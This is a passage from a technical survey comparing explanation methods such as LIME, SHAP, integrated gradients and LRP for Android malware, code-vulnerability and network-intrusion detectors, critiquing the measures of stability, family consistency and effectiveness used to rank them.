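| Mimicus+ | 0.411 | 0.304 | 0.446 | 1 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.446 | 1 |
| DAMD | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 1 |

On DAMD, two LIME runs shared two of their 50 top instructions on average, and two SHAP runs usually shared none. An analyst who re-ran SHAP on the same app would get an almost entirely new list to investigate. The white-box methods score 1 because they involve no random sampling, so their perfect score isn't evidence that their explanations are right.

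Efficiency has no fixed threshold, since it depends on how long an analyst can wait. On an ordinary processor, the gradient took an average of 0.005 seconds per input, LRP 0.05, LIME 0.21, integrated gradients 0.30, SHAP 4.8 and LEMNA 180. LEMNA took about an hour for the largest DAMD app. The paper's summary says both recommended methods take less than 0.05 seconds, which contradicts its own average of 0.30 for integrated gradients. LIME was faster than integrated gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, but the times for black-box methods such as LIME exclude creating and classifying the altered copies.

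For robustness to attack, Warnecke and colleagues relied on published attacks instead of running their own, and gave all six methods the lowest rating.

### Explaining a copy of the detector

The study also tested a way for an outside auditor to use white-box methods without access to the detector's weights. The auditor collects the detector's predictions for many files, trains a surrogate network to imitate them, and applies the white-box methods to the surrogate.

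For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, the researchers trained surrogate models with one, two and three hidden layers and compared their LRP explanations with those of the original model. About seven of the top ten features matched on Drebin+, and the overlap on Mimicus+ was about 0.55. They conclude that a surrogate is a good alternative to black-box methods.

But the Drebin+ surrogates agreed more with each other, at about 0.85, than with the detector they imitated. An auditor who relied on agreement among several surrogates would therefore overestimate how well they described the detector. The experiment also has no control. A network trained on the same apps with their true labels, without querying the detector, might share as many top features with it, in which case the overlap would reflect the data more than successful imitation. The method requires unlimited queries, which a commercial service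 may not allow.

### How well the recommendation stands up

Descriptive accuracy is the only one of the six criteria that directly tests whether an explanation matches the detector. A program that ignored the detector and printed the same ten features for every file, such as the ten most common in known malware, would do very well on four of the criteria, because its output would be sparse, always available, identical on every run and immediate. Only descriptive accuracy could show that its explanations are unrelated to the detector, and the comparison includes no random or model-free ranking to show what such a program would score.

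The study did not include a weight randomisation test either, although integrated gradients and ε-LRP had mixed results in that test on image classifiers. The test would take little compute on Drebin+, using signed attributions and only the features present in each app.

Setting deleted features to zero favours integrated gradients with an all-zero reference. This can't explain why LIME and SHAP did worse, because the study's versions of both also switched features off by setting them to zero.

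The recommendation is therefore sound within limits. For a neural network whose weights are available, integrated gradients and LRP give better explanations than black-box methods with small sampling budgets, and their explanations don't change between runs. The results don't show that either method would beat a well-estimated SHAP explanation, and they don't apply to tree ensembles.

### Later tests on malware and network traffic

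Bhusal and colleagues reached a similar ranking in their experiments on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT found the relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. However, the security experts they interviewed rated the explanations' usability as very poor. The researchers conclude that numerical scores alone can mislead, because a method with good scores may still give irrelevant features high importance.

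The ranking of white-box methods is much less settled. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) applied all six criteria to integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, using neural networks that detect intrusions in three network traffic datasets. LRP did best on most criteria overall, and integrated gradients did best on robustness and efficiency, but the results varied greatly between datasets.

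They also changed what two of the criteria measure. For descriptive accuracy, they ranked the features for a whole dataset and left the top ones out of both training and testing, which resembles remove-and-retrain. On CICIDS-2017, accuracy stayed the same or rose as they removed LRP's top features. This may be because the dataset has redundant features. For example, it includes both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance, and a retrained network needs only one of them.

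Their completeness test changes an input's top two features in small steps and counts the explanation as valid if the predicted class changes. For port scans, the share of valid explanations was:

| Method | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 100% | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 95% | 31% |
| DeepLIFT | 0% | 98% |

A low share doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because a detector whose features carry overlapping information may give the same classification whichever two features change. The reversal between the datasets still makes it hard to recommend one white-box method for all intrusion detectors. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three in production yet.

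The sparsity ranking of 2019 has not held up. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, compared existing methods with their own network, which produces its explanation together with its verdict. They tested five security tasks, and SHAP was sparser than integrated gradients on four of them. LEMNA, the least sparse method in 2019, was sparser than integrated gradients on all three tasks that it could handle. One task used 135 features of PDF documents, as Mimicus+ does, which allows a rough comparison:

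| Method | Sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues | Sparsity, Shreekumar and colleagues | Overlap between runs, Warnecke and colleagues | Overlap between runs, Shreekumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.858 | 0.904 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.446 | 0.116 |
| SHAP | 0.716 | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.170 |
| LEMNA | 0.727 | 0.970 | 0.304 | 0.381 |

The newer study rescaled every feature to have an average of zero, so a value of zero means "typical" rather than "absent". That alone could change which attributions are large. The three black-box methods are unstable in both studies, but the degree of instability depends on the setup. Across the five tasks, the overlap between two runs of SHAP ranged from 0.170 to 0.771.

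Shreekumar and colleagues also replaced deleted features with random values instead of zeros. Occlusion, which changes one feature at a time and records the effect on the output, did best in this test. It involves no random sampling and was perfectly stable, so an outside auditor could use it instead of LIME. Occlusion took about 75 seconds for the whole PDF test set, compared with 194 for LIME, 402 for SHAP and 11 for integrated gradients.

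Speed also depends on the model. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses tree ensembles to detect malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. The tree-specific version of SHAP explained 11,392 samples in about 13 seconds, while LIME took 278 seconds. This reverses the 2019 result, in which KernelSHAP was more than twenty times slower than LIME on average.

### Keeping the altered inputs realistic

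LIME's stability score can also be misleadingly good. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when explanation methods query a detector with impossible traffic. Its rules require, for example, that a connection's maximum packet size be at least its average, and that TCP flags be zero for any other protocol. Ordinary LIME breaks such rules freely.

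They prove that if two detectors give the same output on every input that obeys the rules, any explanation method that queries them only on such inputs produces the same explanation for both. If a method also queries impossible inputs, the explanations can differ, even though the detectors' outputs would always match on real traffic. Mohseni and colleagues prove a related result for Windows programs. When groups of features depend on each other, the mixed inputs that interventional SHAP creates can't have the same distribution as real files.

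The researchers then built a version of LIME that draws realistic values and repairs any broken rules before it queries the detector. They compared it with ordinary LIME on four traffic datasets and three kinds of model. In six of the twelve combinations, ordinary LIME gave the same top features on every run. With the new version, the average overlap in those six cases was 0.575. The new version changes the sampling and adds the repairs at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that a perfect stability score may come from the way LIME creates its copies.

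The choice of inputs also affected the ranking by accuracy. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced top-ranked features with their average values and correlated the attributions with the change in the neural network's output.

| Method | Ordinary inputs | Rule-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

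SHAP ranks first in both columns, but it ranked last in the 2019 study. The two studies used different scores and different SHAP settings, but the reversal is consistent with the suspicion that poor estimation lowered SHAP's ranking in the older one. The table is weaker evidence about whether realistic inputs improve explanations, because the test itself can produce unrealistic inputs, such as an average value for a yes-or-no protocol field, which no real connection would have.

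### Code flaws and real crashes

Detectors of code flaws have moved from short snippets to graphs, in which nodes represent parts of the program and edges represent the flow of data and control. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) adapts the earlier criteria and adds new ones to compare explanations of these detectors. The researchers, who included Warnecke and one other member of the original team, tested nine general explanation methods and three designed for graphs.

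One of the new criteria, contrastivity, measures whether explanations of flawed and sound code point to different kinds of nodes. The experimenter takes the 10% of nodes with the highest attributions and counts how often each kind occurs, such as a function call or a comparison. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of kind $i$ for flawed and sound code, the score is

$$\chi^2=\frac12\sum_i\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{p_i+q_i}$$

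The score is 0 if both groups contain each kind of node in the same proportion, and 1 if they have no kinds in common. Ganz and colleagues found that the graph-specific explanations related better to the meaning of the code. But flawed code may contain more of certain kinds of node, and then even randomly chosen nodes would score above 0. A baseline of such nodes would show how much of the score comes from the explanation.

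Two years later, part of the same team questioned this whole approach. According to Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, descriptive accuracy gives inconsistent results for flaw detectors, and an explanation can score well while pointing to code unrelated to the flaw. They therefore checked explanations by trying to crash the program:

1. Take the lines of code that the explanation ranks highest.
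2. Run a directed fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs and steers them towards those lines.
3. Reproduce any crash and record which lines the program executed on the way.
4. Compare those lines with the explanation.

One example is a known flaw in the software library Libxml2. A text that is too long makes its length counter overflow and turn negative, so the program reserves too little memory and the next copy writes past the end of it. GNNExplainer, a graph-specific method that did worst under the 2021 criteria, highlighted code close to the line that crashes. In the full comparison, graph-specific methods outperformed the others, which contradicted the advice of the earlier studies.

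The crash test doesn't measure faithfulness, however. If a detector has learned to react to semicolons, a faithful explanation will highlight semicolons and fail the test, while an unfaithful one that always points to memory operations will pass. The fuzzer also can't check code it can't reach.

The crash test is more useful to a programmer who has to repair the flaw. Choosing an explanation method by its crash results would be circular for a developer who wants to know whether the detector has learned the right thing, because the choice favours methods that point to real flaws whatever the detector does. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) suggests first selecting the attribution method with existing criteria, such as those of 2019 and 2021, and then checking whether the detector points to the right lines, so that a mismatch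 is more likely to come from the detector.

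## Three checks designed for Android malware analysis

Fan and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain why their detector flagged one app. Only one feature, the permission to read text messages, appears in the top five of both methods, and they disagree about whether it suggests malware. LIME gives it a weight of +0.011, which counts towards "malicious", while SHAP gives it −0.085, which counts against.

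Both numbers could be right. The published lists give each feature's weight but don't show whether the app has the feature. Suppose the detector is linear with a positive weight $w$ for the permission, and the app doesn't request it. If LIME's altered copies can switch features on as well as off, its regression recovers the positive weight $w$. SHAP gives $w(0-\mathbb{E}[x])$, which is negative because lacking the permission makes the app look less suspicious than average. An analyst comparing the two numbers would then see a contradiction, although the methods measure different things.

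Fan and colleagues studied LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchors and LORE, and found that the methods often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between their explanations of the same decision was below 0.3 on every dataset. The team therefore designed three measures to help an analyst choose between the methods.

### Five malware collections and 295 features

Fan and colleagues' study appeared in 2020, and the journal version followed in January 2021. The malware dates from 2010 to 2018 and comes from five collections. The researchers combined each collection with 10,000 Google Play apps that no VirusTotal scanner had flagged. They used about half of the apps for training and the rest for testing.

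The classifiers had to separate malicious apps from harmless ones (malware detection) and assign malicious apps to families of related malware with similar behaviour (family identification). The main study used random forests, in which 100 decision trees vote. The table gives their results. The F-measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found.

| Collection | Malicious apps | Families | F-measure in detection | Accuracy in family identification |
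|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 1,260 | 49 | 0.977 | 97.6% |
| Drebin | 5,560 | 179 | 0.974 | 94.9% |
| FalDroid | 8,407 | 36 | 0.977 | 91.5% |
| RmvDroid | 9,133 | 56 | 0.972 | 81.4% |
| AMD (a fifth of each family) | 4,741 | 71 | 0.964 | 89.9% |

Each app has 295 yes-or-no features: 259 calls to Android functions, 33 permissions and 3 intents, which are messages that request an action. The features come from FeatureSmith, a tool that had collected them from scientific papers four years earlier. Fan and colleagues concede that the list may not cover newer malicious behaviour.

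### Stability across near-identical models

All the comparisons use one measure of overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of top $k$ features in two explanations, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

For the flagged app, LORE returns a rule with four conditions. One of them, a call that reads the phone number, is also among SHAP's top four features, so the overlap is $2\times1/(4+4)=0.25$. With $k=5$, SHAP contributes five features but LORE still has four, so the overlap falls to $2/9\approx0.22$. The average overlap for this app across all ten pairs of methods is about 0.14.

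The formula ignores the signs of attributions, so the permission to read text messages counts as agreement between LIME and SHAP. The comparison is stricter for rules. Fan and colleagues report an overlap of 0.186 for LORE's explanations of one app from the GoldDream family. The overlap is 0.186 only if "sends a text message = true" and "sends a text message = false" count as different conditions. If the comparison ignored the true and false values, the overlap would be 0.25.

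To measure stability, the researchers train $\alpha$ classifiers that differ only slightly, explain the same app for each, and average the overlap over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{stb}(x)=\frac{1}{\binom{\alpha}{2}}\sum_{p<q}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(e(f_p,x),\,e(f_q,x)\bigr)$$

Here $e(f_p,x)$ is the set of top features for classifier $f_p$. The forests had 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. On the Genome collection, the same ten features had the highest information gain in all four forests, in slightly different orders.

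LIME and SHAP reached a stability of about 0.85. Anchors and LORE stayed below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. The results were similar for four forests of 100 trees that differed only in their random seeds.

A low score can come from randomness in the explanation method as well as from the change of model. Fan and colleagues observe that two runs of LORE on the same model can differ considerably, and they attribute LEMNA's low score to the random starting values of its fitting procedure. Explaining a single forest four times would show how much of the instability comes from the explanation method alone.

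However, explanations can score high while repeating the same error. Mohseni and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the detector never uses. If it does, the explanations of four forests trained on the same apps would all contain this error and look stable.

### Family consistency

Apps from one malware family do similar things, so Fan and colleagues expect similar explanations for them and different explanations for other families. For an app $x_i$, let $S_i$ be the test apps that the classifier assigns to the same family and $D_i$ the apps that it assigns to other families. The score is

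$$\mathrm{rob}(x_i)=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)-\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{t\in D_i}\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_t)$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives the averages for the FalDroid collection with five features per explanation.

| Method | Overlap within a family | Overlap between families | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
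| Anchors | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

Two apps from the same family typically share about four of the five features in their LIME explanations. Scores vary widely between families, especially for SHAP, which scores 0.875 on mobiletx and 0.097 on youmi. LEMNA scores 0 on fakedoc, which means its explanations of fakedoc apps are no more similar to each other than to its explanations of apps from other families.

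Fan and colleagues call this measure robustness and take the low scores as a sign that small changes to an app can easily alter its explanation. The experiment doesn't establish that, because two apps from one family can differ in many features and the researchers didn't try to attack any explanation.

Wrong family names can also lower the score. Experts labelled the Genome apps by hand, but each app in the other four collections got the family name that more than half of the VirusTotal scanners agreed on. *AndroTruth* (2025) compared expert labels for 8,172 malicious apps with labels from automated tools that combine scanner results. It found cases where two or more tools agreed on the wrong family, and the tools often confused families that share code. A classifier trained on such labels may split one real family in two, which raises the overlap between families, or merge two families into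 one, which lowers the overlap within it. Either error would reduce the score of even a perfect explanation method.

### When the detector itself is inconsistent

An explanation can show exactly what a model computes and still differ between apps in the same malware family. DREBIN, an Android malware detector from 2014, is a linear model, so its weights show directly what it computes. It explains a verdict by listing the app's five features with the largest positive weights. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues rebuilt the detector and examined these lists for the ten largest malware families in a dataset close to the original.

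Most apps in the families basebridge and batterydoctor had largely the same five features, but the lists varied considerably within fakeinst and opfake. The explanations used no sampling or approximation, so the variation came from the detector's weights, the differences between the apps and the decision to show only five features. A method that faithfully explained this detector would get a low family consistency score on fakeinst. In the study by Fan and colleagues, LIME's overlap within a family also named fakeinst was 0.94, but that study used a different detector with far fewer features.

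Daoudi and colleagues also criticise the fixed length of the lists. The number of features with positive weights ranged from 4 to more than 100 per app. If an app has 100 such features with nearly equal weights, the top five account for about 5% of the evidence for malware, and tiny differences determine which five the analyst sees. An analyst can learn little from the weight of 0.966 that DREBIN gives one app's top feature without knowing the sum of the other features' weights.

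Many of DREBIN's features are interchangeable, which makes varied lists more likely. On apps from 2019, the full detector used about 1.2 million features and had an F-measure of 0.979, while a version with 19 features reached 0.908.

### Effectiveness

An explanation can do well on the first two measures without describing the malware detector at all. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector. By their formula, a method that always returned the same few carefully chosen features would score $1-1=0$ on family consistency, because its lists would overlap completely both within and between families, although their text suggests that such a method could score well. A better counterpart to the edge detector would be a program that listed each app's rarest features without using the malware detector. It would be perfectly stable, and members of a family would often get similar lists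 because they share code.

The same problem occurs with analysis written by language models. *Malaika* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for analysing malware, notes that a system can look stable because it consistently reports too little of what the malware does.

The third measure, effectiveness, therefore tests explanations against the classifier. The experimenter changes the values of the top $k$ features, for example from 1 to 0, and checks whether the predicted label changes. If $x_i^*$ is the altered app and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of test apps, then

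$$\mathrm{eff}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x_i\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i^*)\neq f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The table gives the order of the methods on this measure and their average running times across the datasets.

| Method | Rank in malware detection | Rank in family identification | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1 | 0.5–1.6 |
| SHAP | 4 (close to Anchors) | 2 | 0.1–4.5 |
| Anchors | 3 | 3 | 52–156 |
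| LORE | 2 | 4 | 71–216 |
| LEMNA | 5 | 5 | 2.1–2.6 |

With longer lists, changing LIME's top features altered nearly every label. On the Genome collection, changing the top five altered the label for 71% of the malicious apps. The changed features always included a call that reads the subscriber's identity. Anchors and LORE were so slow that the full set of explanations took nearly two months.

The effectiveness check suits some methods better than others. Anchors looks for conditions sufficient for a verdict and, as in the deletion test, scores badly if removing them doesn't change the verdict. LORE is also at a disadvantage when $k$ is large, because its rules contain only three or four conditions on average.

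Effectiveness is close to descriptive accuracy, one of Warnecke and colleagues' criteria, although Fan and colleagues present it as something those criteria lack. It gives less information than descriptive accuracy, since with a threshold of 0.5, a fall in the malware score from 0.99 to 0.51 counts the same as no fall. The study also has no random baseline, and changing 20 of 295 features at random might often move an app into another of the 179 families.

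The researchers also compared LIME's top features with human analyses of three malware families and found that they matched well. Apps in the fakeinst family, for example, pose as installers and send text messages to premium-rate numbers. LIME's top features for them include the permissions to send messages and install packages. This match makes the explanations plausible, but it can't show that they are faithful, and the comparison didn't cover the other 68 families in the AMD collection.

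### Neural networks and other classifiers

A follow-up by Fan and colleagues applied the measures to near-identical versions of three other kinds of classifier. They trained neural networks for 98 to 101 iterations, and varied the number of neighbours from 8 to 11 in a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar apps. For support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary, they changed only the tolerance that decides when training stops, from $10^{-7}$ to $4\times10^{-7}$.

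LIME and SHAP were again the most stable, with much higher scores on the support vector machines than on the neural networks. The test may account for part of that difference, because so small a change in tolerance probably leaves the classifier almost unchanged. LIME was the most effective method on every classifier. Its family consistency was good only for lists of fewer than five features, while the other methods had weak family consistency at every list length. Fan and colleagues conclude that LIME seems the most suitable method for malware analysis. They tested five black-box methods and no white-box methods, so their evidence supports LIME only as a choice among those five.

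### Why these are not randomisation tests

None of the study's three measures destroys what a classifier has learned, although its title uses the term "sanity checks". A randomisation test does so by replacing the model's weights or shuffling the labels, and an explanation passes only if it then changes. The stability measure requires an explanation to stay much the same after a tiny change to the model. A good method should pass both tests. The table shows how some imaginary methods that list five of the 295 features would perform.

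| Imaginary method | Overlap between near-identical models | Overlap after the model is destroyed | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same five features for every app | 1 | 1 (fails) | 0 |
| The app's five rarest features | 1 | 1 (fails) | Probably positive |
| Five features drawn at random on each run | 0.02 | 0.02 (passes) | About 0 |
| Faithful explanation | High | Low (passes) | Depends on the detector |

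The stability check detects random lists of features, and a randomisation test detects methods whose explanations don't depend on the model. Neither detects a method whose explanations depend on the model but are consistently wrong about it. The effectiveness check can detect some of these errors because it tests what happens when the listed features change.

Fan and colleagues chose not to use the tests from 2018 because researchers had applied them mainly to gradient methods for image networks. But the label-shuffling test doesn't require gradients. An experimenter could train a forest of 100 trees on shuffled labels, explain its predictions for the same apps, and compare these explanations with the originals using the same overlap measure. If LIME's overlap stayed near 0.85, its stability would be little reason to trust it. If the lists contain only features that the app has, the overlap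 expected by chance would be higher than the 0.02 in the table, for example 0.1 for an app with 50 features.

### Why LIME looks stable in one study and unstable in another

Fan and colleagues measured a stability of about 0.85 for LIME, while Warnecke and colleagues measured 0.480 on Drebin+ and 0.040 on DAMD. The two studies define stability differently. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same neural network, whereas Fan and colleagues ran it once on each of several similar models.

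That difference alone should have lowered the second study's scores, because both the model and LIME's random sample change in that study. The scores need not be lower if LIME used the same altered copies for every model, since that would remove the sampling noise.

The type of model explains only part of the gap. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability fell as the recorded event sequences grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree ensemble. Yet in the follow-up by Fan and colleagues, LIME remained fairly stable on neural networks too.

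The number of features clearly matters on DAMD, where inputs are very long, but it can't explain everything. Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector has only 135 features, compared with 295 here, yet LIME's overlap between runs on it was still below one half.

Using too few altered copies is a likely cause of this inconsistency. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one input. Each run selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently. Using more copies reduces the problem, although *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *BayLIME* (2020) also reports that limiting the number of queries to save time makes repeated explanations less consistent.

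If Fan and colleagues used 5,000 copies, as in the original timing experiment for LIME, the effect would be large. In an ordinary regression, the random error of a coefficient is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the difference between the number of copies and the number of features. For equally complicated detectors, the error with 5,000 copies and 295 features would be about 3.6 times smaller than with the 500 copies and 135 features of the PDF experiment.

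*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds in synthetic experiments that lists of top features are also more stable when the features' attributions are further apart. For example, if two features had attributions of 0.30 and 0.20, each with a random error of 0.05, they would swap places in about 8% of runs. With attributions of 0.21 and 0.20, they would swap in about 44%. A forest that relies on a few strong signals, such as the call that reads the subscriber's identity, would therefore make most methods look more stable.

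The published results don't separate these causes. An experiment could do so by running LIME on the same detector with 500 and with 5,000 copies and measuring both kinds of stability each time. Until then, an analyst who uses LIME should repeat the explanation for the detector they are using and not rely on either study's score.

### Explanations of a whole detector

Later researchers adapted the three measures to global explanations, which describe a detector's behaviour on a whole dataset rather than on a single app. *Evaluating Rule-Based Global XAI Malware Detection Methods* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2023) tested five methods that turn a trained classifier into a set of rules. One rule gives an app a 4% chance of being malware if its code never reads the subscriber's identity and makes at most one call to the function for reading the phone number. Otherwise the chance is 87%.

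The researchers redefined each measure. For stability, they measured the overlap between the complete sets of rules from repeated runs. For robustness, they extracted rules from 2,000 apps, replaced ten of the apps, extracted rules again and measured the overlap between the two sets. For effectiveness, they reversed the rules' conditions and counted how many verdicts changed.

| Method | Classifier | Rules | Stability | Robustness | Effectiveness |
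|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Random forest | 55 | 96.15% | 95.56% | 91.65% |
| inTrees | Random forest | 12 | 0% | 0% | 86.64% |
| deepRED | Neural network | 3 | 0% | 0% | Not measured |
| REM-D | Neural network | 2 | 0% | 0% | Not measured |
| ECLAIRE | Neural network | 2 | 0% | 0% | Not measured |

The zeros probably exaggerate the differences. ECLAIRE's two rules contain more than 100 features each, so if the comparison requires identical rules, a single changed threshold makes a rule count as new. SIRUS uses fewer than three features per rule, and its designers built it to produce stable rules. Its rules are also less accurate than the forest, at 92.47% compared with 98.97%. Li and Gadyatskaya compare the rules' predictions with the true labels, which doesn't show how often they match the predictions of the forest the rules are supposed to explain.

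Yu's (2024) master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, extended the measures to global explanations that rank features. A different method scored highest on each measure. Partial dependence, which averages the detector's output at each value of a feature, was the most stable at 93.97%. The Morris method, which changes one feature at a time from many starting points, had the highest robustness at 95%. Accumulated local effects, which adds up the effects of small changes in a feature, reached 100% on effectiveness. An analyst choosing among these three would first have to decide which property matters most for the task.

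## How explanations respond to small changes and to attack

Fan and colleagues explained how several near-identical detectors classified the same app. Another test keeps the detector fixed and changes the input slightly. If two files are almost identical and get the same score, an analyst would expect similar explanations. An attacker might want to alter a file so that its explanation points to harmless code while the verdict stays the same. Warnecke and colleagues therefore included robustness to attack among their six criteria.

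### Two measures of sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed infidelity, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation $\Phi$ that a small change in the input can cause:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

The radius $r$ sets what counts as small. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the size of the input change, which gives the local Lipschitz measure:

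$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert y-x\rVert}$$

Lower values mean more stable explanations, and maximum sensitivity is never more than $r$ times $L$.

Suppose a detector reads the entropy of two sections of a Windows program, each scaled from 0 to 1. High entropy suggests compressed or encrypted contents. The detector's score is the higher of the two values, $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. File A has entropies (0.51, 0.50) and file B has (0.50, 0.51), so both score 0.51. The Euclidean distance between the two inputs is about 0.014.

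| Method | File A | File B | Change in explanation | Change divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) | 0.72 | 51 |
| SHAP, all-zero reference | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) | 0.014 | 1 |

The gradient's maximum sensitivity at file A is 1.41 for any radius above 0.007, because the detector has only two possible gradients. Its Lipschitz measure is 200, because the gradient switches only 0.007 away from A. The Lipschitz measure grows without limit as a file's two entropies get closer together. Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it. They estimate it by sampling nearby inputs, which can miss the input that changes the explanation most.

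Like the other stability scores, these measures don't test faithfulness. An explanation that never changes has a perfect maximum sensitivity of 0, and explanations can also stay stable when the model's weights are randomised. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised their Inception network layer by layer, the maximum sensitivity of integrated gradients, computed without the input factor, started at 0.26, ended at 0.30 and never exceeded 0.41. However, the infidelity of the same explanations rose from 0.0001 to about 3,500.

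### Curvature and unstable models

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter the explanation. The altered photograph looked almost the same, and the network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map was very different. In their experiments, LIME and other methods that alter the input were generally less stable than gradient methods. Sampling noise may account for some of this, since instability is measured by dividing the difference between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, and random differences between two runs of LIME produce a very large ratio when that distance is tiny.

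*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explains the gradient's behaviour geometrically. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient changes direction abruptly as the input moves along it, although the output stays constant. In the entropy example, the inputs that score 0.51 form two straight segments that meet at a right angle, with file A on one and file B on the other. Networks built from ReLU units have many such corners.

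The corners become round if a smooth function replaces ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta t}\bigr)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly the same function as ReLU, while a small one gives a gentle curve. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at $p$, rescaled to length 1, and $q$ is a nearby input with the same output, then

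$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the weights, and $d$ is the distance along the surface. On a strongly curved surface, $d$ can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look identical can have very different gradients. The proof covers only the gradient, but experiments suggested that something similar holds for guided backpropagation and LRP.

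An unstable explanation can therefore be a faithful explanation of an unstable model. A slight rise in the second section's entropy has no effect on file A's score, and the same is true of the first section's entropy for file B. An analyst can confirm this by querying the detector. Adding 0.005 to the first section's entropy raises A's score and leaves B's unchanged. An explanation that gave both sections equal credit would be more stable but would describe the detector's response to these small changes less accurately.

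However, the gradient is accurate only over a short range. At A it predicts that lowering the first entropy by 0.2 would lower the score by 0.2, but the score would fall by only 0.01, because the second section would then determine it. Sarpong and Commey describe the real conflict as between fidelity at a single input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the choice depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model should see unstable influences, while someone who wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs the features that matter consistently. An analyst auditing a detector is mostly in the same position as someone debugging a model.

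### Manipulated explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues changed photographs imperceptibly so that the explanations matched a picture they had chosen, while the network's output stayed almost the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) also describes attacks that change the decision but keep the original explanation.

The photograph experiments required full access to the network, though Baniecki and Biecek list later attacks that needed only its outputs. In the attacks that preserved an explanation, the attacker had to tamper with the model as well as the input. Such tampering is a realistic concern for a company that buys a trained detector or lets someone else train it. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a tampered model can also give misleading explanations for Android malware.

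The theory in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why such tampering is hard to notice. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A model's outputs on real data don't determine its gradient in directions that lead away from them, so two detectors can agree on every real file and have different gradients. The weight randomisation test doesn't detect this manipulation, because the manipulation is stored in the weights. Randomising them removes it, so the explanation changes and the method passes.

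### From photographs to programs

For a detector with yes-or-no features, the smallest possible change to the input has length 1. A radius below 1 therefore includes no other real app, and every explanation method gets a perfect sensitivity of 0. For this reason, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare an input only with nearby test examples when the data is discrete.

Such a comparison also needs care. In the earlier detector, permission either to send or to read text messages is enough to add 0.7 to the score. If an app can only send them, SHAP attributes 0.7 to the sending permission. An otherwise identical app that can also read them gets the same score, but SHAP attributes 0.35 to each permission. Changing this one feature changes the explanation by about 0.49, as SHAP's rule for dividing credit requires.

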